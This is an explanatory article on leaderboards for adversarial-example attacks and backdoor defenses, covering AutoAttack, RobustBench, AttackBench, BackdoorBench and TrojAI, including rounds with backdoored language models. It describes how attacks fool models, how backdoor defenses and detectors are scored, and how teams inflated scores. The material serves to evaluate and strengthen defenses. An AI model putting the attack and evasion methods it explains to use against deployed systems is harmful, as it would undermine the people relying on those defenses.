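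The first attack in AutoAttack, APGD (Auto-PGD), adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps to explore the permitted changes. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the error or if progress has stalled. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on, at ever shorter intervals.

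This attack measures error by cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct class. If that probability is almost 1, the computer may round the gradient to zero, leaving the attack with no direction in which to change the input. A defense can cause this without making the model any more robust. For example, multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 leaves every answer the same but pushes the probability of the top class close to 1.

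The second attack is APGD with a measure of error that such scaling does not affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the top three scores are 10, 8 and 5, and the first belongs to the correct class, the DLR is $-(10-8)/(10-5) = -0.4$. Scores of 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000 also give −0.4. A positive value means that the model now gives a wrong answer. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

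Changing the measure of error made more difference than changing the step size. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 models. The best standard version of PGD, using cross-entropy, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to APGD while keeping cross-entropy reduced this to 54.00%, and then replacing cross-entropy with DLR reduced it to 48.53%.

FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, then checks whether that change is within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can work against models whose misleading gradients cause the other three attacks to fail. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

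AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, and each tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed. The download page shows a shortened version with two attacks and 50 images. The model labeled 46 images correctly before the attacks. APGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of those, and APGD with DLR fooled it on one of the remaining 27. The model therefore withstood both attacks on 26 of the 50 images, or 52%. Under the full AutoAttack, the same model scored 59.53% on the whole test set. The full version is stronger, so the lower score in the demonstration must come from the small sample, where chance typically shifts the result by about 7 points.

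Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 points lower for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defenses and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### Models that RobustBench excludes

RobustBench excludes three kinds of model that often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Some have gradients of zero, for instance because they first round the pixel values to a few levels, so gradient-based attacks can't work out how to change the image. Others make random choices while classifying an image, so the same photograph may get different answers and robust accuracy has to be defined differently. The third kind solves an optimization problem for every image before answering, which makes the gradient very hard to calculate or requires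 a lot of computation to do so.

Testers can attack such models, but usually only with adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues decided that reliable scores mattered more than accepting every defense, so RobustBench ranks only models that AutoAttack can test properly. This excludes some randomized defenses that come with mathematical guarantees. The team admits that the rules could discourage research on the excluded designs and promises to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

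### How a model enters the ranking

Designers must have a public paper and give the organizers the trained model, privately if they wish. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. Designers who have not yet handed over the model can submit their own AutoAttack result. The site marks such results as "unverified", and the organizers may later remove them.

A verified entry therefore means that someone other than the designers attacked the finished model. Nobody has retrained it from scratch, so a team could train ten models and submit the best, and readers would not know how well the method usually works.

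Testing finished models gives very stable results, however. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 percentage points for each model. Results for backdoor defenses vary far more from run to run, partly because many of these defenses retrain the model. Software versions had a larger effect than seeds. On the 5,000 ImageNet photographs that RobustBench uses, clean accuracy differed by up to 0.16 points (eight images) between versions, so the organizers specified which versions to use.

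Most of the models are in a collection called the Model Zoo, and a researcher can load one with two lines of code. It has 76 models for the main CIFAR-10 test, including one with no defense. The collection is especially useful to people who design attacks, many of whom used to test on the same two well-known defenses. On one of these, the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points, and an attack could gain that much by exploiting a quirk of a single model.

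### Warnings and attacks from outsiders

In AutoAttack, Square Attack usually lowers robust accuracy only slightly after three attacks that use gradients. If it lowers it by more than 0.2 points, or 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, AutoAttack warns that the robust accuracy it reports may be too high. Croce and colleagues introduced this rule after testing the k-Winners-Take-All defense. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. The team then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

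RobustBench also accepts outside attacks, including adaptive ones, and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported to the site. On the CIFAR-10 list of RobustBench, some attack other than AutoAttack has lowered the scores of 16 of the 98 defended models. In 12 of those cases, the designers had found the lower score themselves, and it was at most 0.37 points below AutoAttack's. The other four fell much further:

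| Defense | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known | Rank by AutoAttack alone | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 1 | 2 |
| MeanSparse, smaller model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3 | 7 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 5 | 16 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | 94 | 94 |

Without the outside attack, MeanSparse would have ranked first. Another MeanSparse model would also have ranked first on the CIFAR-100 list, but an adaptive attack lowered its robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, and RobustBench now ranks it second. The site marks AutoAttack's results for Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All as possibly unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse, so the warning can miss a defense whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. The other 82 defended models on the CIFAR-10 list may include more such cases, since many have probably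 never been tested with an adaptive attack.

### The top models in 2026

In spring 2026, these were the leading models on four of RobustBench's lists:

| Images and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, distance of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.62% | 59.68% |

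An ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the same list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The leading model's clean accuracy is only about one point lower, but attackers can still fool it on roughly a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

The most influential early defense, published in 2018, scores 44.04% on the main list. The leader in early 2021 reached 66.56%, a rise of more than 22 points in about three years. Over the next three years, the record rose by only 7 points. Most of the best defenses still use the 2018 defense's method, adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during training.

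The ranking reflects model size and the amount of training data as well as the training method. The leading model, from 2024, is very large and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. One 2023 paper has two models on the list, scoring 70.69% and 67.31%. The better one is larger and was trained on 50 million synthetic images instead of 20 million. The gap between these two models is wider than the gap between first and fifth place, so a new method could rank several places higher just because its designers had more computing power.

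As of April 2026, the list's newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, recorded the last change to RobustBench's main code in March 2025 and its latest release in April 2025. That release was still current in May 2026. The top-ranked defense may therefore no longer be the best one published, which is a risk for any leaderboard that depends on volunteers.

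### Rankings at other limits

A ranking at 8/255 can differ from one at another limit. For instance, model A might have a robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255, while model B has 55% and 40%. RobustBench would rank A higher because it uses the 8/255 limit, although B's robust accuracy is twice as high at 12/255.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on the size of the change and found that nearly every defense changed rank. Under $\ell_2$ limits, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places. Scionis and colleagues propose a score that covers all sizes of change. The score is based on how far a model falls short, across the whole range, of the highest robust accuracy that any model reached at each size.

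Such a score avoids an arbitrary limit but gives weight to perturbation sizes that may not matter to a particular user. It also depends on which models are compared, since adding a strong model can lower the other models' scores. Publishing the whole curve for each model would let readers choose the limit that suits them, and RobustBench could still use 8/255 for its main ranking.

### How AttackBench tests an attack

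Results for attacks are often incomparable too. Each new attack appears to beat its predecessors, but the tests often use different models, different code and more computing power. Cinà and Pintor, who had complained at Dagstuhl about attacks that malfunction during tests, helped build a leaderboard to compare attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into five stages.

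They first chose five models to attack for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, with one undefended model in each group. The defended models included k-Winners-Take-All, against which AutoAttack had performed poorly.

In the second stage, every attack can make up to 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which calculates the model's answer, or a backward pass, which calculates the gradient. An attack that needs one of each per step can take 1,000 steps. Limiting the number of steps instead would favor attacks that make many queries in each step.

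The software counts queries without altering the attack's code. Once an attack has used up its query budget, the software returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack doesn't crash but makes no further progress. The software also saves the smallest successful change the attack finds, because some attacks return only their last attempt.

Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, while others, such as APGD, look for any successful change within a given limit. To compare the two types, Cinà and colleagues run the second at ten limits and divide the 2,000 queries among those runs. For example, if an attack fails at 1/255 and 2/255 but succeeds at 4/255, the software then tries 3/255 and keeps narrowing the range until it has tested ten limits.

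The third stage scores each attack on each model, and the fourth averages each attack's scores over the models. The fifth ranks the attacks separately for four ways of measuring a change: the number of altered values ($\ell_0$), the total size of the changes ($\ell_1$), the straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) and the largest single change ($\ell_\infty$).

### Local optimality

The third stage produces a score called local optimality, which compares an attack with the best results pooled from all the attacks. For each image, the pool keeps the smallest change that any attack found. One attack may do best on a frog and another on a truck, so the pooled results can be better than those of any single attack.

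Robust accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, and it falls sooner for a stronger attack. The area under this curve is therefore smaller for stronger attacks. Local optimality is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where $\rho$ is the model's clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the size of change at which the pool fools the model on every image, $A$ is the area under the curve for the attack, and $A^*$ is the area for the pool.

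Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10. An attack that never succeeded would have an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the pool's area is 3 and the attack's is 4.5, the score is

$$\xi = \frac{9 - 4.5}{9 - 3} = 0.75.$$

Each area equals the average size of the change needed to fool the model, counting images the model already gets wrong as zero and capping the rest at 10. In this example, the attack needs an average change of 4.5, while the pool needs 3. A score of 1 would mean that the attack did as well as the pool on every image, and a score of 0 would mean that it never succeeded with a change smaller than 10.

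The pool reflects only the best results of the attacks tested, so even a perfect score does not prove that an attack found the smallest possible change. These attacks are all ready-made, and an adaptive attack might do better.

### Few strong attacks and many weak copies

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attack designers' own code. They count an implementation once for each way of measuring changes to the input. They report 815 experiments, but their breakdown, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, adds up to 650.

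Only a few attacks did consistently well. The table gives the leading attacks, with their average local optimality on CIFAR-10 as a percentage:

| Measure of change | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN and APGD | 92.9% | DDN |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | Targeted APGD |

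Targeted APGD, which aims at particular wrong classes, is part of AutoAttack. It ranks first under $\ell_\infty$, which is reassuring about RobustBench because its main list uses that measure. None of the leading attacks uses a fixed step size, which supports Croce and Hein's criticism of the fixed step size in PGD.

The team also had a stake in the results. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio helped design σ-zero, and Rony helped design DDN and AdvLib, one of the libraries with the best scores. This does not make the ranking wrong, and anyone can examine the code, but an independent group should repeat at least the close comparisons.

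Speed can matter as much as strength. Under $\ell_1$ on ImageNet, APGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%, but APGD took about three times as long. The VFGA attack was very fast on CIFAR-10 and fooled the models on 94.4% of images, but it succeeded on only 63.6% of ImageNet images.

The same attack can perform very differently in different libraries. Under $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its designers' code and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original uses one. The extra starts use up the shared query budget before the attack can try smaller changes. ART's version might do much better with more queries, but anyone who used it with this budget would have overestimated a model's robustness.

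The designers' own code is not always the best version. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% under $\ell_2$ and 39.1% under $\ell_\infty$, while AdvLib's scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used the DLR loss, which probably explains much of the gap.

Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors but describe only three, all of which cause crashes. One makes an attack crash if any of its starting images fails to fool the model. A tester would notice a crash, but the weak APGD in ART runs normally and returns plausible numbers.

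AttackBench includes a check for such silent failures. With no limit on the size of the change, a working attack should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image. Without a limit, the BB attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, so something was wrong with its code or with how it ran in this test.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise testers to check an attack's code before relying on it. Testers also need more than the top-ranked attack, because the best attack varies from image to image. Scionis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AttackBench, point out that the benchmark scores attacks one at a time and gives each the same number of queries. They divided one query budget among several attacks and found that some needed only 100 or 200 queries to contribute all they could. Under $\ell_2$, their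 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defenses with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

### Adding an attack without re-running the others

AttackBench stores the result for every image, so researchers can rank a new attack without re-running the old ones. Suppose it holds results for attacks P and Q on four images that the model labels correctly, and somebody adds attack R. The table shows the smallest successful change that each attack found.

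| Image | P | Q | Pool of P and Q | R | Pool of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 4.25 |

Here the clean accuracy is 1 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 8. Before R is added, P scores (8 − 5)/(8 − 4.5) = 0.86 and Q scores 0.71. R improves the pool on the second image, so P falls to (8 − 5)/(8 − 4.25) = 0.80 and Q to 0.67. R scores 0.73, between the two. This update requires running only R, because the new scores for P and Q can be calculated from stored numbers.

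Nobody could work out the new pool's average of 4.25 from the averages 4.5 and 5.25 alone, because it depends on which images R did well on. RobustBench's standard results file for a model has the same limitation, because it contains only overall accuracies. If two outside attacks each fool a model on 100 images that AutoAttack missed, together they could fool it on anywhere from 100 to 200 such images.

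AttackBench identifies each image by a hash, a short code calculated from the image's contents. Two teams can therefore confirm that they used the same images without sending each other copies, which might violate a license. The results file also gives the number of queries and the running time. Unlike the sizes of the changes to the images, running times can be compared only if the teams used similar hardware.

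Cinà and colleagues tested 42 implementations under $\ell_2$ on five CIFAR-10 models. The designers of a 43rd need only five new runs to compare it with all the others, rather than the 215 (43 × 5) they would need if they had to repeat every test. This makes AttackBench the clearest working example of the kind of record that Abad and colleagues want.

The leaderboard saves work only while the protocol stays the same. Every attack has to be run on each new model, and changing the query budget means rerunning everything. If somebody finds a mistake in one library, that library's results need replacing, and the pool may change too.

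Contributors can submit their own results files. If a file understated the size of an attack's changes, it would improve the pool and lower every other attack's score. Anyone who has the altered image can easily check a successful attack by measuring the image's distance from the original and running the model once to see whether it gets the label wrong. The results files that Cinà and colleagues describe contain the distances but not the altered images, so contributors would have to supply the images separately.

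## Leaderboards for backdoor attacks and defenses

TrojAI, a US government program, opened a public leaderboard for backdoor research in 2020, and the BackdoorBench project has published test results since 2022. Abad and colleagues nevertheless called for reference leaderboards in 2025 and ran thousands of their own tests. They mention BackdoorBench only briefly, as a test of 12 defenses under limited threat models.

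The figure of 12 is out of date, since the 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* describes code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses, up from 8 and 9 two years earlier. A journal published the extended *BackdoorBench* paper in August 2025, three months before Abad and colleagues' study appeared. But the complaint about coverage is partly fair, because the project's systematic tests cover only 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defenses.

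### How BackdoorBench works

BackdoorBench splits a test into stages. An attack program produces a folder with the poisoned images and the backdoored model, and every defense program reads folders in that format, so users can run any defense against any attack without writing code to connect them. The project's website has a leaderboard of results and lets visitors download the images and trained model for a chosen dataset, model, attack, defense and poisoning rate. Someone with a new method for repairing models can start from the same backdoored models that the BackdoorBench team used.

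The team tested the 12 attacks and 16 defenses on four datasets and four types of model, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Testing every combination would give 12 × 16 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 15,360 results, but the team reports 11,492, so at least a quarter are missing. Some gaps are unavoidable. For example, three of the defenses rely on a component called batch normalization, which two of the four models lack. Someone with a new defense would need at most 960 runs to test it against every attack in every setting, and wouldn't have to rerun the earlier defenses.

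The team left out methods that have too many settings or whose results vary a lot under the same settings. This keeps the leaderboard reliable, but it excludes the defenses that are hardest to reproduce, which most need an outside test.

BackdoorBench reports clean accuracy (CA), attack success rate (ASR) and the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. The last metric shows whether a defense restores the right answer. If a defended model labels a stop sign with a yellow square as a "yield" sign, and that isn't the label the attacker chose, the attack has failed but the label is still wrong. Restoring the right answer was hardest on the datasets with the most classes.

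The leaderboard also combines CA and ASR into a defense effectiveness rate (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}})}{2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the drop that the defense causes. In the road-sign example, defense A cut ASR from 97% to 5% and CA from 92% to 90%, so its DER is (1 + 0.92 − 0.02)/2 = 0.95. Defense B, which made the model answer "stop" to everything, gets (1 + 0.97 − 0.82)/2 ≈ 0.58. Using no defense gives 0.5. A reader who sorted by DER alone would conclude that ruining the model is slightly better than leaving it alone.

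### What the BackdoorBench tests found

At a poisoning rate of 5% on one common model, most defenses weakened most backdoors without much loss of clean accuracy. BadNets was easy to remove, but Blended, which is just as old, resisted most defenses on all four datasets, so an attack's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to remove. Most defenses did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, the largest dataset, than on the other three.

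More poisoned images made a backdoor harder to remove for defenses that filter suspicious images out of the training data, probably because they miss more when there are more to find. But with NAD and three other methods that retrain the model on clean images, ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. The team suggests that a heavily poisoned model fits clean images less well, so retraining changes it more. In one attack, the backdoored model's accuracy on the clean images set aside for retraining was 99% at a poisoning rate of 5% but 92% at 10%.

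Heavier poisoning and the missing Narcissus runs may therefore both have contributed to the fall in NAD's ASR as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5% in Abad and colleagues' tests.

The defense ABL is an even more extreme example. It picks out the most suspicious training images and then makes the model unlearn them. Against the same attack, none of the 500 images it picked were poisoned when 5% of the training set was poisoned, but all 500 were when 10% was. A paper that tested ABL only at 5% could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that tested it only at 10%.

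Settings mattered most for defenses that remove parts of the network, where a small change to the pruning threshold could greatly alter both CA and ASR. I-BAU was much less sensitive, but the team varied only one of its settings, on CIFAR-10. Its heavy loss of accuracy under Abad and colleagues' defaults may therefore come from another setting or from the harder dataset.

### Why Abad and colleagues could reuse so little

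Comparing the two studies' choices shows how little a second team can take from an existing record:

| | BackdoorBench | Abad and colleagues | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (road signs), Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
| Models | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 | ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121, ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 |
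| Poisoning rates | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% | 0.5%, 1%, 5% |
| Attacks | 20 with code, 12 in the grid | 5 | BadNets, Blended, WaNet |
| Defenses | 32 with code, 16 in the grid | 13 in the main results | ABL, I-BAU, NAD, Scale-Up, Spectral Signatures |

At most 45 tests (5 × 3 × 3) have the same defense, attack, poisoning rate, dataset and model in both studies, which is under 2% of Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs. Treating the two versions of ResNet-18 and of VGG-19 as identical would raise the number to 135, still under 5%. It would also be risky, because Song and colleagues found that I-BAU and NAD swapped ranks between ResNet-18 and PreAct-ResNet18.

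Abad and colleagues had good reasons for some of their choices. They wanted a larger dataset, which BackdoorBench's results support, and they favored defenses from 2022 to 2024. None of the 32 defenses in BackdoorBench seems to date from later than 2023. The nine conferences that Abad and colleagues searched accepted 84 papers on backdoor defenses in 2024 and 2025, not counting NeurIPS 2025. Researchers who propose a new defense and need recent baselines therefore have to run them themselves.

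On its website, the *BackdoorBench* team promises continuous updates and everything needed to reproduce the leaderboard. In November 2025, however, the project's code page listed 16 attacks and 28 defenses, four fewer of each than the paper. The link to the backdoored models had also stopped working for a time before the team replaced it. The project has continued beyond its first paper but has not kept up with the field.

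Newcomers also tend to build new benchmarks instead of extending old ones. TrojanZoo, a similar project, has code for 8 attacks and 14 defenses. Yu and co-authors (2024) complain that most backdoor benchmarks focus on one kind of data and that TrojanZoo is hard to extend to other kinds. *BackdoorLLM* covers language models, with 8 attack strategies and 7 defenses. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers diffusion models, which generate images. Some of this division makes sense because an image classifier and a text generator need different tests, but each project has its own code to maintain.

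### TrojAI and its hidden models

TrojAI is short for "Trojans in Artificial Intelligence", where a trojan is a backdoor. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI program in 2020, and NIST, the US standards agency, ran its leaderboard. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, with a backdoor that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

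The program assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and cannot inspect how the supplier trained it. A detector therefore examines the model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. For most rounds of the contest, the organizers trained hundreds of models, about half of them with backdoors. They published some as a training set and kept the rest secret as a test set and, usually, a holdout set.

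Teams never received the secret models. Each team packed its detector and the software it needed into a single file called a container and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes, ran each container on a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the score. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, explains that NIST did not send out the test models because people could have studied them by hand, and the program's goal was detectors that work automatically. This approach required extra engineering, because researchers usually watch their own code and fix it when it fails, but a container has to run unattended on someone else's machine. A team whose container crashed had to wait for the next update to see the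 error.

The program began with image classifiers and later spread to many other kinds of model:

| Type of model | Years | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2020–2024 | 6 | 6,790 |
| Finding objects in images | 2022–2023 | 2 | 918 |
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 2021–2023 | 6 | 6,882 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2023–2024 | 4 | 1,912 |
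| Cybersecurity, such as detecting malicious files | 2022–2024 | 6 | 2,568 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 3 | 194 |
| Total | | 27 | 19,264 |

### Scoring a detector's confidence

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a detector most when it is confident and wrong. If $p$ is the probability it gives that a model has a backdoor, and $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

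$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

The leaderboard averaged this score over all the hidden models, and a lower average was better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. In the invented example below, a detector is right about three models and wrong about one. The last two columns show what happens if its designers move every answer closer to 0.5, which is called clipping.

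| Hidden model | Detector's answer | Penalty | Clipped answer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Clean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Clean | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 1.16 | | 0.56 |

Clipping improves the detector's score from worse than uninformed guessing to better, although the detector still makes the same mistake and is no better at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. Teams in TrojAI learned to clip their answers and spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities.

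The organizers eventually made ROC-AUC the main score, which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. The detector in the table scores 0.75 with or without clipping, because clipping does not change the order of its probabilities.

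Neither score is reliable when the test set is tiny. One language-model round had only 12 hidden test models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector that guessed at random would typically get an ROC-AUC about 0.17 above or below 0.5. With the 288 test models of the February 2021 image round, the typical difference would be only about 0.03.

The leaderboard also showed each team's best submission, which tends to inflate the scores of teams that submit often. The *Results* page of NIST's leaderboard documentation warns that the scores are "only indicative of trojan detector performance on the specific dataset" and do not measure a detector's general quality.

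### Detectors that worked in only one round

NIST's warning was justified. The organizers still had the containers, so they could run detectors from three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other rounds. A detector from ARM and the University of California San Diego did well in its own round, in December 2020, but poorly on models from the other two. Some of the February 2021 detectors from a Purdue and Rutgers team worked well in their own round and on the August 2020 models, and reasonably well on the December models. SRI International's entries did well in the February round but poorly on the earlier models.

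The organizers also checked whether detectors had memorized the public models. For the February 2021 round, they compared scores on the 1,007 public models with scores on the two hidden sets of 288 models each. Three early detectors from the Purdue and Rutgers team scored very well on the public models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next detector met the round's target. It did better than the earlier three on the hidden sets but worse on the public models, so public scores alone would not have shown the improvement.

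A team can also tune a detector to a hidden test by submitting many versions and keeping whatever raises the score. The holdout set was meant to detect this, because teams did not get regular scores on it. Reese and colleagues found no sign of such tuning, since test scores were not much better than holdout scores. However, the published graphs cover only three teams in one round.

In the later sensitivity tests, many detectors still worked well when the type of model or the source of its training data changed. But they were extremely sensitive to other details, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the kind of trigger. This is a serious weakness because a buyer may not know how the supplier trained the model and will certainly not know the trigger.

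False alarms remained a problem throughout the program. Some clean models have natural weaknesses that look like backdoors, for instance because they have learned to associate cows with grass. Unlike separate papers, the program collected rival detectors in one place, so the organizers could combine them. Combinations of several teams' detectors beat combinations of one team's detectors, although the performance of combinations did not always carry over to the holdout data.

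### Scoring the removal of backdoors

IARPA extended the program in 2022 to include removing backdoors, and the organizers built datasets for this in 2024. They ranked the results by a score called Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{CA}_{\text{after}}}{\text{CA}_{\text{before}}}.$$

Multiplying the two parts means that a method must do well on both. The road-sign example shows the difference from BackdoorBench's DER:

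| | CA | ASR | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92% | 97% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Defense A | 90% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Defense B | 10% | 0% | 0.58 | 0.11 |

The ruined model scores close to zero on fidelity, so fidelity is the better summary of the two. On image classifiers, the best method in the final report reached a fidelity of 0.97, compared with 0.52 for simply pruning the network.

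Language models were much harder. For them, the organizers replaced CA with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These are four of the seven entries from a leaderboard snapshot of December 2024:

| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest Fidelity | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
| NIST's example code | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
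| Lowest ASR | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

The entry with the lowest ASR reduced its models to guessing on MMLU, where questions have four possible answers and guessing gets about 25% right. The top score of 0.52 was only about 0.09 higher than an entry would get by returning every model unchanged. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 hidden models had no backdoor, and the rules give full marks for attack removal on such models. Unchanged models would therefore score 1 on nine models and 0 on the other 12, for an average of 9/21, or 0.43. Three of the seven entries scored lower than that. The scores also imply that the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time before any repair, so the winner lowered ASR by only about 14 points.

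Reference rows, such as a score for doing nothing, make a leaderboard's results easier to interpret. Anti-BAD, a competition on backdoored models, lists two such rows. Models trained only on clean data averaged 87.45 points over six tasks, and a simple baseline that averages several backdoored models scored 81.15. The top entry beat the clean models, so its score must reflect something besides the removal of backdoors.

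### Open results or hidden tests

BackdoorBench and TrojAI have nearly opposite strengths. Anyone can download BackdoorBench's models, check a result that looks wrong and compare a new defense with older ones. But researchers can also adjust a new defense until it does well against BackdoorBench's attacks, and readers may never know how many versions they tried. RobustBench and AttackBench also publish their test material and carry the same risk.

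TrojAI made such tuning harder, but outsiders had to rely on NIST to run the tests correctly and keep the server going. Now that the program has ended, newcomers can compare their detectors with the old ones on the hidden models only if somebody keeps running the tests or releases those models and the old detectors.

The two projects also measure different things. TrojAI worked only with finished models and did not cover defenses that clean the training data. About 40% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues surveyed act at least partly before or during training, so they could not have been entered in their usual form. BackdoorBench includes such defenses, but its grid mostly measures how well a method produces a clean model, which is of little use for judging a detector that only raises an alarm.

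Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped more outside researchers would participate, though researchers around the world did use the public datasets. They do not say why so few joined. The effort may have put people off, since each team had to name a contact at its institution and package its detector for NIST's server. Conferences did not require a TrojAI score, so researchers could publish a detector without taking these steps.

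A future leaderboard could combine the two designs. After each round, the organizers would publish its models and results so that others could check and reuse them, and would build new hidden models for the next round. They would also keep every submitted container and run the old defenses on the new models. TrojAI's reruns of its early image detectors show that this is possible, and they revealed failures that did not appear in the original scores.

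## Why a fixed test can overrate a defense

Hidden models make it harder to tune a defense to a test, but the organizers still choose the attacks before they see the defense, so a leaderboard can show only that the defense withstood those attacks. A real attacker can wait until the defense is published, read the paper, study the code and build an attack around whatever looks weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one method that works.

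Ranking defenses makes this worse. Suppose 100 teams submit defenses to a leaderboard. Ten are fairly good, with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the other 90 offer no protection. If five of the 90 happen to interfere with the standard attacks and score 70%, the top five places all go to defenses that do not work, even if nobody cheats.

### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses against adversarial examples accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine made the gradient useless to standard attacks. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on image changes that the defenses' designers had set.

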